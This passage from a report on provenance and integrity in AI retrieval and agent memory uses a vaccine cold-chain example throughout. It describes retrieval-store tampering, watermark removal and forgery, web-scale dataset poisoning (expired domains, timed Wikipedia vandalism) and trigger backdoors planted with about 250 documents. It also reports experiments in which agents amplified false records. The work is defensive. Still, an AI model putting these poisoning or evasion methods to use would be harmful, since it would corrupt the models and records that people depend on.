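2. It compresses the result with a codebook from a source it trusts, which must not be the party whose codes it is checking.
3. It marks the entries where its own value lies so close to a boundary that a rounding difference could change the code.
4. It accepts the stored embedding only if every code matches its own, except that a marked entry may have the neighbouring code.
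5. It overwrites the stored codes with its own.

Without the last step, a dishonest publisher could still pick the more useful code at each marked entry. That choice exposed at most 0.16% of questions at the recommended settings, and overwriting removes the choice. The verifier could overwrite everything without comparing first, but then it would not detect tampering with the store.

The check caught all 60 tampered embeddings in the FAISS test. It also accepted every honest embedding in samples from a desktop computer, an Apple laptop and the Raspberry Pi. Without the allowance for rounding, about 9% of honest BGE-M3 embeddings would have failed in the 8-bit format. In the product quantisation samples, all or nearly all matched exactly, because small differences rarely change the coarse codes. Product quantisation is therefore one of the easiest formats to check by code, although an angle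 check is useless for it.

The check requires one embedding computation per passage. An Apple laptop took 277 seconds to process the 57,638 documents on its main processor and 106 seconds on its graphics processor. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight passages per second slowed the language model by 23 to 31% while it was generating text, so the checks should run when the model is idle.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested only simple indexes that compare the question with every document. Large databases often link similar passages so that a search can follow the links and skip most of the store. An attacker could hide revision 3 by rewriting these links, without touching its text or codes, and nobody can recompute the links from a passage's text alone. The tests also leave out documents in other languages, dedicated AI chips, and attackers who change both text and embeddings. An operator has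 to remeasure the rounding allowance after any change of hardware or software. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and sells software in this field, but they have published their code and data.

### Proving that a search left nothing out

Even if every embedding is correct, the search service can withhold revision 3 and return revision 2. For exact lookups, an authenticated index prevents this. Suppose the manufacturer sorts its documents by number, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list and signs the root. The distributor asks for everything from D-100 to D-199. The service returns the matching documents along with the last one before D-100 and the first one after D-199, and uses the tree to show that they occupy consecutive positions. An omitted document would leave a gap in those positions. The proof adds only a few hashes per document. The distributor also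 needs a recent root, because the service could use an old root to present an outdated list as current.

A search by meaning can't rely on a fixed order of passages, because a passage close to one question may be far from another. The distributor could download all the embeddings and run the search itself. This is practical for 57,638 documents with 384 four-byte numbers each, which take up about 89 MB, but it would be slow and expensive for a much larger store. The store's owner may also want to keep the contents private.

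VeriRAG, a 2026 system by Lin, Cui and colleagues, uses a zero-knowledge proof instead. The service first publishes a commitment to its whole store, and later proves that it got its results by running the search program correctly over that store. According to Liu and colleagues, a proof for a 37 GB dataset took 96 seconds to produce and 3 seconds to check. That delay is acceptable for a vaccine shipment but probably too long for a person chatting with an assistant.

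VeriRAG's proof covers an approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the store and sometimes misses the closest passage. The proof therefore shows the distributor that the service followed the agreed program, but not that it found the closest passage. It also can't show whether the service left a document out of the store.

### Credibility scores from a committee

A complete search over authentic documents may still return text from a publisher the distributor has never heard of. TrustRAG has experts score each document in advance and counts the scores in the ranking. Each expert proves, without revealing the score or their identity, that they are a registered member, have not voted twice and have chosen a score within the permitted range. A group of computers adds up the hidden scores, and a blockchain records the result so that no single party can rewrite it. The ranking then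 uses

credibility = (sum of scores) / (number of experts × highest possible score)

rank score = a × similarity + b × credibility

where the operator chooses the weights a and b.

Liu and colleagues state that a high score shows the committee's approval and does not make a document true. They also assume that dishonest members stay below a threshold, but credibility is an average, so even a dishonest minority can change it. Suppose ten experts score documents from 0 to 10. If seven honest experts give a poisoned document 2 each and three dishonest ones give it 10 each, its credibility is 0.44, compared with 0.20 if all ten had given it 2. The manufacturer then publishes revision 3, and only four experts have scored it, each giving it 9. The formula still divides by all ten experts, so revision 3 has a credibility of 0.36 and ranks below the poisoned document if the two are equally similar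 to the question.

The committee's approval doesn't guarantee that an embedding matches its text either. TrustRAG registers a hash of each, but Liu and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the embedding encodes the text. The search service also chooses the list of candidate passages, and a client can recheck the ranking only within that list, so the check wouldn't detect a service that left out revision 3.

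The computing takes fairly little time. On a laptop, the faster of two proof methods took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds per vote, and adding up 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds. The experts' work would take far longer, about 8,300 hours in total if five of them each spent ten minutes on every one of 10,000 documents. Liu and colleagues timed the system and tested whether it detects tampered totals, but not whether the scores make answers more accurate.

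### Limiting the effect of a few bad passages

Another approach accepts that some retrieved passages may be bad and limits their effect on the answer. In *Certifiably robust RAG against retrieval corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed a method that provably limits this effect. Such a limit can come from a simple vote, in which the software retrieves ten passages, asks the model for an answer based on each passage alone, and takes the most common answer.

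Suppose seven passages lead to "8 °C", two lead to "12 °C", and one gives no answer. By changing one passage, an attacker can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the lead is g votes and the attacker controls k passages, the answer is safe as long as

2k < g

Here g is 5, so changing any two passages cannot change the answer, but changing three could. The vote requires ten calls to the model instead of one.

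This guarantee assumes that most of the retrieved passages are good. An attacker who can add unlimited documents, or steer their embeddings, could fill all ten places. The method also needs several independent passages that each contain the whole answer. If only the manufacturer knows the permitted range, its one passage could be outvoted by three forgeries. If a question requires combining two documents, neither passage alone contains the answer. Authenticated origins would make the vote safer, because the software could then allow each publisher only one vote, however many documents it has added.

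### Citations and influence

Many systems show which passages an answer came from, but the model writes those citations itself. A citation to revision 3 does not prove that the model used revision 3. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measure the two separately. They compare the cited documents with those that human annotators marked as necessary. To estimate a document's influence, they remove it, run the model again and calculate

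influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the cited sources)

where each change ranges from 0, for none, to 1, for no overlap at all.

Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 53.53% of 7,405 questions that each require two documents, and its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the annotators. The model therefore often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong. Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence in this test, because each question came with ten documents and would have required eleven runs of the model.

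Their evidence on influence is a single example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. The removal test sorted the ten retrieved documents as follows:

| | Influence above the threshold | Influence below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi's test probably measured how easily a small model rephrases its answer, as well as which documents it relied on. The average influence was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the least influential of the ten documents must have scored at least 0.65. Removing any document, relevant or not, changed most of the wording. The results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that one citation did not reflect real use and that seven uncited documents shaped the output.

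A removal test can also miss real influence. If removing a passage lowers the model's probability for "8 °C" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same even though the passage mattered. If the manufacturer's instructions and a regulator's guideline both give the range, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Faizan and Alharthi suggest comparing the model's word probabilities, which would detect the influence in the first case but might not in the second. As with the temperature reading, an inspector could instead change the range in every retrieved passage and run the model again.

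### What the large vendors offer

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered source citations for retrieved documents, but none offered cryptographic provenance for the document collections behind them. Amazon's service, for example, returns a source address with each passage. The software can log that address, but nobody can check it against a publisher's signature. The comparison relies on vendors' documentation from 22 May 2026, so one of them may have added such a feature since then. With the services it describes, the distributor would have to store the manufacturer's signatures itself and verify each passage before it reaches the prompt.

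## What happens to provenance when data are copied?

A signature from the vaccine's manufacturer helps the distributor only if every program that copies the file keeps the signature. Photos and videos often lose their signatures when they are copied. Suppose the driver who collects shipment S-204 photographs the display on fridge-17 with a camera that attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. The driver sends the photo through a messaging app, and a colleague saves it and uploads it for the agent. The agent receives a picture of a display reading 4.1 °C, but probably without the signed record.

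### How a copy loses its credentials

A screenshot makes a new file from the colours on the screen. The signed record is stored in the original file beside the image data and never appears on the screen, so the new file doesn't contain it. Many apps also discard everything except the image when they process an upload.

Resizing can leave the record in the file but make it invalid, because the record contains a hash of the image data. If a program shrinks the photo by averaging neighbouring pixels, two pixels with brightness 100 and 104 become one with brightness 102, and the hash no longer matches. Re-encoding, which compresses the picture again, also changes the data, even when the difference is invisible. A validator then reports the same mismatch as it would if someone had edited the photo to change the display from 9.4 to 4.1.

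Software that supports the C2PA standard can avoid both problems by signing a new record that includes the old one, but every program in the chain has to support the standard. In TV Technology, a Sony spokesperson says that exporting, format conversion, compression and screen recording can lose provenance. Adobe says it can't guarantee support at every publishing destination.

The AI service itself may remove the provenance record. *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a single unconfirmed report on OpenAI's forum, describes a picture that passed OpenAI's public verification page but had no credentials left inside a chat. The distributor can avoid this risk by having its adapter check the original file before any software prepares it for the model, and store the result as a separate label.

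### What social platforms did with them

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms using the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used only one video, so it doesn't show how the platforms treat photos.

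Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted visible labels instead. In its first audit, also in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and 169 of them (33%) were labeled correctly. Its second audit, in March 2026 (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*), used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, compares the results with the type of metadata in each file. Google and OpenAI used C2PA records, while Meta used an unsigned IPTC tag.

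| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata the platform seems to use |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Not the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | The IPTC tag, but not C2PA |

Anyone can write or delete the IPTC tag, so a platform that relies on it is trusting an unchecked label. The audits also don't show whether platforms kept the metadata, because a platform can read a signed record, display a label and then delete the record. An agent that later downloads the picture would then get no record with it.

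Some files have no credentials even before they are copied. OpenAI had said that all Sora videos had C2PA data, but *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports finding it only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark.

### Finding a lost record again

*Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, describes how watermarks and fingerprints can reconnect a picture with its record.

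A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that can encode an identifier. If the driver's photo loses its signed record, software can read the identifier and fetch a copy of the record from an online store. The pattern survives many kinds of resizing and compression, but a determined attacker can often remove it. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) cites earlier attacks that pushed detection below 50% for three leading types of image watermark. A public detector may make removal easier, because an attacker can keep editing the picture until the detector finds nothing. Someone who learns how to write the pattern can also copy an identifier from a genuine photo into a forged one, and the software will then fetch the genuine photo's record for the forgery.

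A fingerprint is a short summary of how a picture looks. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it changes only a little when the picture changes a little. A simple version divides the photo into 64 squares and stores a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. If a resized copy typically differs from the original in three squares, the software might accept as a match any picture that differs in eight or fewer. But a second photo of the same display, showing 9.4 instead of 4.1, might differ in only two, so the software would match it to the record of the first photo.

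False matches also become more common as the store grows. If unrelated pictures match once in ten million comparisons, a search through a billion pictures will return about 100 wrong ones.

Even when the match is correct, the software can't confirm that nobody altered the resized copy, because the hash in the recovered record belongs to the original file. The software should show the original next to the copy so that someone can compare the temperatures.

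### What a missing record shows

A missing record was weak evidence of forgery in the earlier example, where only 5% of genuine photos had one. It becomes stronger evidence as that share rises. Suppose again that 80% of the photos the distributor receives are genuine, and that 1% of forged photos have a valid record. Let g be the share of genuine photos that arrive with one. Then

P(genuine | no record) = 0.8 × (1 − g) / (0.8 × (1 − g) + 0.2 × 0.99)

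| Genuine photos that arrive with a valid record (g) | Probability that a photo without one is genuine |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

These values of g are assumptions, and copying affects g as much as the choice of camera does. If half of all drivers had a signing camera but only one photo in ten kept its record when copied, g would be only 5%. In TV Technology, Bruce MacCormack, who chairs an IPTC committee on provenance, describes credentials as an "express lane" for media from trusted signers. Unsigned footage may need extra checks, but it isn't suspicious by default.

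The distributor can raise g within its own business by giving every driver an app that signs each photo and uploads the original file directly. Nearly all honest photos will then arrive with a record, so a missing record will be a good reason to hold the shipment.

### Datasets that change after review

Training data can also change between review and use. Suppose the distributor wants to train a small model to read refrigerator displays, using a public image dataset. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that the makers of such datasets often publish only web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the review.

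*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. In the ten datasets studied, $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, would have cost $60. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

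Stored hashes detect such replacements. The publisher computes a SHA-256 hash of each picture at the time of review and lists it next to the picture's address. The user's software downloads the picture, recomputes the hash and discards the picture if the hashes differ. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, publishers added hashes to six of the ten datasets. The team also added a hash check to the most widely used download program, but users have to turn it on.

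Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of 3.3 million images from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the images again from the same addresses. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the images still available, most of them presumably resized or re-encoded by the websites. A fingerprint would accept resized or re-encoded copies, but an attacker can make a poisoned image with the same fingerprint as the original.

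Text datasets involve a similar trade-off. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that records the origin of every line in a dataset and reconnects lines with their records after an edit. In a test that changed 10% of the lines, deleted 5% and added 5%, hash matching reconnected 85 to 87% of the original lines, and comparing embeddings reconnected another 10 to 13%. The embedding comparison accepts any line whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.85. If someone changed "2 to 8 °C" to "2 to 12 °C", the line would probably pass, and the false range would still be attributed to the manufacturer.

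A downloader can also mistake an error page for the real content. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) checked the pages behind 6,156 citations from 2023. Web servers return the code 200 when a request succeeds, but many also send it with an error message or a placeholder. When the researchers treated every 200 as the real page, 21.9% of the pages that had supported a claim in 2023 seemed to no longer support it. After they excluded unusable responses, the figure fell to 5.8%. The study covered cited pages rather than training data, but a dataset builder who relies on the code would make the same mistake.

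Hashes don't help if the bad content was already there when the publisher computed them. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots that many developers use for training, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot process would reach each article. An attacker could vandalise an article just before that moment, and the snapshot would keep the false text after editors had removed it from the site. They estimated that an attacker could do this to 6.5% of English articles, although limits on editing would make the real figure lower. They proposed saving articles in random order, or waiting before including an edit so that editors had time to reverse it.

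### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) examines whether a few bad documents can matter in a dataset with billions of words. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents hidden in the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

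The team trained 72 models, varying the amount of clean data and running each setup three times. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

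The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product. The gibberish attack is easy to measure but does little harm, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

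Other work suggests that the effect of poisoning also depends on the model's size and training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the effect of a given share of poisoned tokens varied with model size and with how far training had progressed. Neither study directly tests the finding about 250 documents, because the first used another kind of attack and the second, though it included gibberish, controlled the share of poisoned tokens rather than the number of documents. Getting poisoned documents into training data seems feasible, since *Agentic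 Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a study in which planted web content got through a realistic collection process.

Spot checks would rarely find a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. Origin records don't reveal the first poisoned document either, because an attacker can publish under a genuine account. But once somebody finds it, developers can use the records to remove everything else from that account and identify the models trained on that material.

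### Wrong labels and signed manifests

Datasets also acquire wrong labels without any attack. People combine and republish them, and each new copy may lose or change the original terms of use. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections, used mainly to train models to follow instructions. More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The team reduced the unspecified share to 30% by checking the dataset authors' own pages and papers.

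A signed dataset manifest can stop further changes of this kind. It lists each item's address, hash, collection date and licence, and the publisher signs the whole list. The distributor's software checks the signature once and then compares every downloaded item with its hash. If someone removes an item from the list or changes its licence, the signature no longer verifies. But the signature will still verify if the publisher copied the wrong licence from Hugging Face before signing, so the manifest also needs a link to the author's own statement of the licence.

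In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published voluntary guidance on securing data for AI systems. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, keep a signed log of where data came from and how they changed, check hashes when data are stored or moved, and sign datasets and later revisions. The clearest public evidence of uptake is older and comes from the six image datasets that added hashes after the 2023 study. Published hashes help only if they are checked. Two older datasets already had hashes in 2023, but most of the popular scripts for downloading those datasets didn't check them.

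### Laws that require marks on AI-generated content

The European Union and California now require marks on AI-generated media, and California's rules will later cover cameras as well.

| Date | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark their output. Users of generators must disclose deepfakes. | Large providers must embed hidden marks, offer visible ones and provide a free detector. |
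| 2 December 2026 | Generators that were on the market before August must mark their output. | – |
| 1 January 2027 | – | Large platforms must detect and display provenance data, and may not knowingly remove it. |
| 1 January 2028 | – | Makers of cameras and recorders must support marks on captured content. |

The EU rule requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Content already in circulation before August doesn't need one, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026.

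California's law applies to providers with more than one million monthly users and does not cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the hidden mark must identify the content, the system and its version, and the date. A violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. In August 2026, the state senate was considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the one-million threshold. CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026) records a law of 30 September 2026 that revised the rules for platforms and limited them to provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard.

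Early compliance with California's law was patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies that seemed large enough for the law to apply. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven apparently had none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

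Even full compliance would not authenticate a human-made photo. Suppose 20% of the pictures the distributor receives are AI-generated, and its software recognises 67% of those, the best rate in the March audit. The probability that an unmarked picture is AI-generated then falls from 20% to about 8%:

(0.2 × 0.33) / (0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08

A forger can use a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks, so that almost none of the forged pictures carry one. The distributor then learns almost nothing from a missing mark. If a warehouse manager types a false reading of 4.1 °C, neither law requires a mark, because no AI generated the reading.

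A mark can also cast doubt on genuine evidence. Both laws cover content that AI has altered as well as content it has created. If the driver uses an AI tool to brighten a genuine photo of a display reading 11 °C, the photo may get a mark that leads someone to dismiss it as fake.

An analysis for the California Legislature describes the 2026 marks as disclosures that content is "fake" and the 2028 marks as disclosures that it is "real". The 2028 marks come closer to authentication, but a camera can sign a picture it did not take, as Nikon's Z6III has done.

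### Privacy

A signed record can endanger the person who made it. WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses, has long warned that provenance data could reveal who filmed an event and where. A government could require provenance data to identify the photographer. People who leave the data out for safety, or can't afford a new device, might find that nobody believes their footage.

The standard's designers reply that using it is optional, and they list privacy and human rights among its requirements (C2PA, 2025). The standard doesn't require the photographer's name, and it lets people remove some details, such as a location, from an earlier record. California's law also restricts what the operators of detection tools may collect and keep about their users.

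The opt-in reply is convincing while few honest files have credentials. In the calculation above, when g is 5%, a photographer who leaves them out loses almost no credibility, because the photo still has a 0.79 probability of being genuine. If g reached 99%, the same photo would look like a probable forgery, and a person in danger would have to choose between safety and credibility. California's 2028 rule may raise g because, according to Morgan Lewis, it concerns marks that devices include by default.

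Leaving out the photographer's name may not keep them anonymous. If a camera signs every photo with its own certificate, anyone who has two of its photos can tell they came from the same camera. One picture published under the photographer's name could then identify the person behind an anonymous one. A maker can prevent this by giving many cameras the same certificate, but if one owner misuses it, revoking it affects every camera that shares it.

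## Does an authenticated origin make a statement true?

The vaccine can still be spoiled even if the driver's photo keeps its signed record, the storage instructions match the manufacturer's signature, and fridge-17's reading passes every check. Giovanny and colleagues prove the general point in a lemma called "Integrity is not truth". A hash depends only on the bytes of a record, and a signature shows only that an authorised party wrote them. Neither computation uses any fact about the world. If fridge-17 signs "4.1 °C", the signature is equally valid whether the vaccine is at 4 °C or 10 °C, so it can't show which temperature is real.

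A signed reading can still be good evidence, even though the lemma rules out a guarantee that it is true. If audits show that fridge-17's readings are right 99 times in 100, the distributor has reason to believe the next one. The audits provide that reason, and the signature links the new reading to fridge-17.

### How a validly signed statement can mislead

| Cause | Signed statement | What could reveal the problem |
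|---|---|---|
| The signer lies | The manager signs that S-204 never left the cold store, knowing that it did | Gate scans from another team |
| The signer makes a mistake | The manufacturer publishes a range of "2 to 18 °C" after a typing error | A regulator's guideline |
| Someone deceives the signer | Fridge-17 signs 4.1 °C with an ice pack against its probe | A second probe |
| The statement is out of date | Revision 2 of the instructions was correct when the manufacturer signed it | A signed list of current revisions |
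| The signer lacks the competence | The carrier signs that the vaccine is still potent | A list of subjects on which each signer may report |

Giovanny and colleagues treat false statements by authorised writers as a separate class of failure. Signatures make these statements traceable but don't prevent them.

True statements can also combine to suggest something false. Suppose S-204 spent Tuesday night on the loading dock, and the agent receives three signed records: S-204 entered fridge-17 at 06:50 on Wednesday, fridge-17 has stayed between 2 and 8 °C since Monday, and the permitted range is 2 to 8 °C. A hasty reader wrongly concludes that S-204 has been cold since Monday.

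In tests by Giovanny and colleagues, false claims split into pieces got past every check. They also prove that no check on single items can catch every such combination. Each piece can have a genuine origin, contain no command and persuade nobody alone, because the false conclusion forms only when the model reads the pieces together. They cite a study of planted memories in which sets of six pieces succeeded 77.1% of the time and pairs 43.8%. Having a language model audit each record reduced that attack by only 3.7%. The effect was weaker in their own tests.

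Even without an attacker, an agent may merge several well-supported facts into one memory and add a relation that none of them supports (*Memory Is a Derivation*, 2026). The distributor can reduce this risk by requiring one record that answers the whole question, such as a continuous temperature log for S-204 from the factory to the truck.

### Semantic laundering

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines semantic laundering as a system treating a poorly supported claim as well supported after it passes through a tool or other interface, even though nothing along the way added support. Only a new observation, or a rule of inference that someone has independently validated, counts as added support. Bondar later designed the Warrant Certificate Authority protocol to prevent semantic laundering.

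Suppose S-204 spent two hours at 11 °C, and the agent has a tool called "stability expert". The tool is another language model with no access to test data. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes that S-204 is safe to release.
2. The agent sends the proposal to the stability expert.
3. The second model replies that two hours at 11 °C does no harm.
4. The host software stores the reply as an observation, because it came from a tool.
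5. The system uses this observation to raise the standing of the original proposal.

One generated claim now supports another, although nobody has examined the vaccine or any data about it. According to Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem, such circular support is inevitable when a system treats statements from the agent and from tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated statements influence how firmly it may assert something. They argue that a stronger expert model would not help because it would still generate statements rather than observe anything.

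The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the paper contains no experiments, so the theorem's importance depends on how many real systems meet those assumptions. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving every tool a type. An "observer", such as a sensor or a database query, supplies observations. A "computation", such as sorting, may transform them. The system never accepts the output of a "generator", such as a language model, as an observation.

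That last rule seems too strict. People trust a temperature probe because someone tested it against a better thermometer. If someone had tested the stability expert on thousands of questions with known answers, its reply would deserve some weight too, as long as it didn't make the same mistakes as the agent. The rule for databases seems too lenient, because a database may contain text that a language model wrote.

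### When an agent cites itself

Suppose the agent guesses on Monday that S-204 is in fridge-17 and writes this into the warehouse database. On Wednesday it asks the database where S-204 has been. The database returns the guess, signed with the warehouse's key, and the agent now has what looks like outside confirmation.

Bondar describes this loop as a risk in the protocol, which would issue a valid certificate for the agent's own guess. Bondar tested a small formal model of the protocol with software that explores every state the model can reach. The software found no loop in the 286 states it explored when agents could not write to or influence certified sources. When agents could do so, it found the loop in three steps.

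In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such a loop keeps running. They started with a store of ten records, nine of which had the same digit wrong. In each of 150 rounds, an agent read eight records drawn at random from the store, used them to answer a question about an invented company's figures, and added its answer to the store.

Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a store of mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and only eight in between. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. The store ended 7% false in the run where the model gave the true answer anyway, and 99% false in the run where it repeated the falsehood. No attacker wrote anything after the start. In a test of larger models, all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store.

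These rates don't carry over directly to working systems. Selecting records by embedding instead of at random changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points in one condition. In a test on 36 real facts, models that saw only false records copied them 71% of the time for the facts least familiar to them and 41% for the most familiar. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) also warns that reusing stored errors does not necessarily amplify them.

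The loop can involve scores as well as facts. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that score their own past work and use the scores to decide which memories to reuse. An agent that overrates a bad decision may imitate it later.

### Breaking the loop

Bondar proposes three remedies, and a system at the protocol's highest level must use at least one:

- The agent can read certified sources but not write to them.
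- A claim gets no standing when the agent that wrote it reads it back.
- An institution reviews what the agent wrote before the source may return it with a certificate.

Read-only access is the most reliable remedy, but an agent that updates stock records needs write access. The second remedy has a gap if two agents share a database. The release agent would give its own guess no standing when reading it back, but a purchasing agent would give that guess full standing. If the purchasing agent then repeats the guess in its own note, the release agent can cite the note.

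*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemIR, a system that separates evidence from conclusions in an agent's memory. MemIR stores the exact words of past conversations, search aids such as names and dates, and claims that a model derives from them. Only a claim linked to stored words can serve as a fact, but a link to someone's exact words doesn't show that the person was right. On BEAM-100K, a test of memory over long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.26, compared with 40.68 for the next best system.

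Chen and colleagues also tested remedies. Marking the source of each record did not reliably reduce the number of stores that ended mostly false, because the marks did not separate true records from false ones. Excluding the agent's own writing would not have fixed these stores either, since nine of the ten original records were false. Admitting only answers that agreed with the majority made matters worse, and stores that began mostly false reached about 99% false records with every model.

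Adding verified records helped, especially early on. The researchers added 15 true records over the 150 rounds, which gave these results:

| When the true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly spread | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but a larger test with 220 runs per schedule gave the same order. A true record makes up a larger share of a small store, so the distributor should check an agent's notes most carefully in its first days.

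### Does certifying sources avoid the need to judge content?

Bondar's protocol certifies sources rather than content because Bondar expects a "certified" label on content to become another way to launder unreliable claims. A content checker has to decide how to divide the content into claims, how to represent each claim, and how much support it has. When the workload is heavy, checkers start approving claims routinely instead of examining them carefully.

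Certifying sources does save work. Fifty refrigerators that log every ten minutes produce about 2.6 million readings a year but need only 50 certificates, and an auditor can examine 50 devices with some care.

But the protocol gives every validly signed answer the standing its source has in that field. Bondar motivates the protocol with data from a retracted study that reaches an agent through a trusted service. If a certified medical database still contains that study, an answer based on it gets the database's full standing. The draft lists incorrect data from registered sources as out of scope. Giving an answer its source's standing also fits poorly with Romanchuk and Bondar's earlier argument that a claim's standing should not come from the channel that delivered it.

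Auditors also judge content, though less often. They can hardly decide that a database deserves standing in pharmacology without asking whether its answers tend to be right. Bondar's third remedy, institutional review, also involves judging content directly. Certifying sources therefore reduces the number of these judgements and makes a named auditor responsible for them, but it doesn't eliminate them. Simple content checks are still worthwhile, because a program needs little judgement about meaning to reject a reading of 41 °C from a working refrigerator.

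### What an authenticated origin makes possible

A signature lets the distributor apply a source's record to its next statement. Suppose 95% of shipments stay within range. Audits show that fridge-17 reports correctly 99% of the time, and fridge-18 90% of the time, whether or not the temperature is in range. After an in-range reading from fridge-17, the chance that the shipment was in fact out of range is about one in 1,900:

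(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

For fridge-18, the same calculation gives about one in 170. Without authentication, someone could send fridge-18's reading under fridge-17's name, and the reading would be judged by fridge-17's better record.

Signatures also help engineers locate an error. If fridge-17 signed 4.1 °C while the vaccine was at 10 °C, the gateway and the database did not change the number, so the fault lies with the probe, its position, the controller or the key.

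If the probe turns out to have been faulty since 1 September, the distributor can withdraw every reading that fridge-17 has signed since then. It also has to find the summaries and decisions based on those readings. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each stored memory's origin, revisions and later uses, which makes this search possible. Giovanny and colleagues describe signed warning labels that operators can attach to stored content without changing its hash, so the original remains available as evidence.

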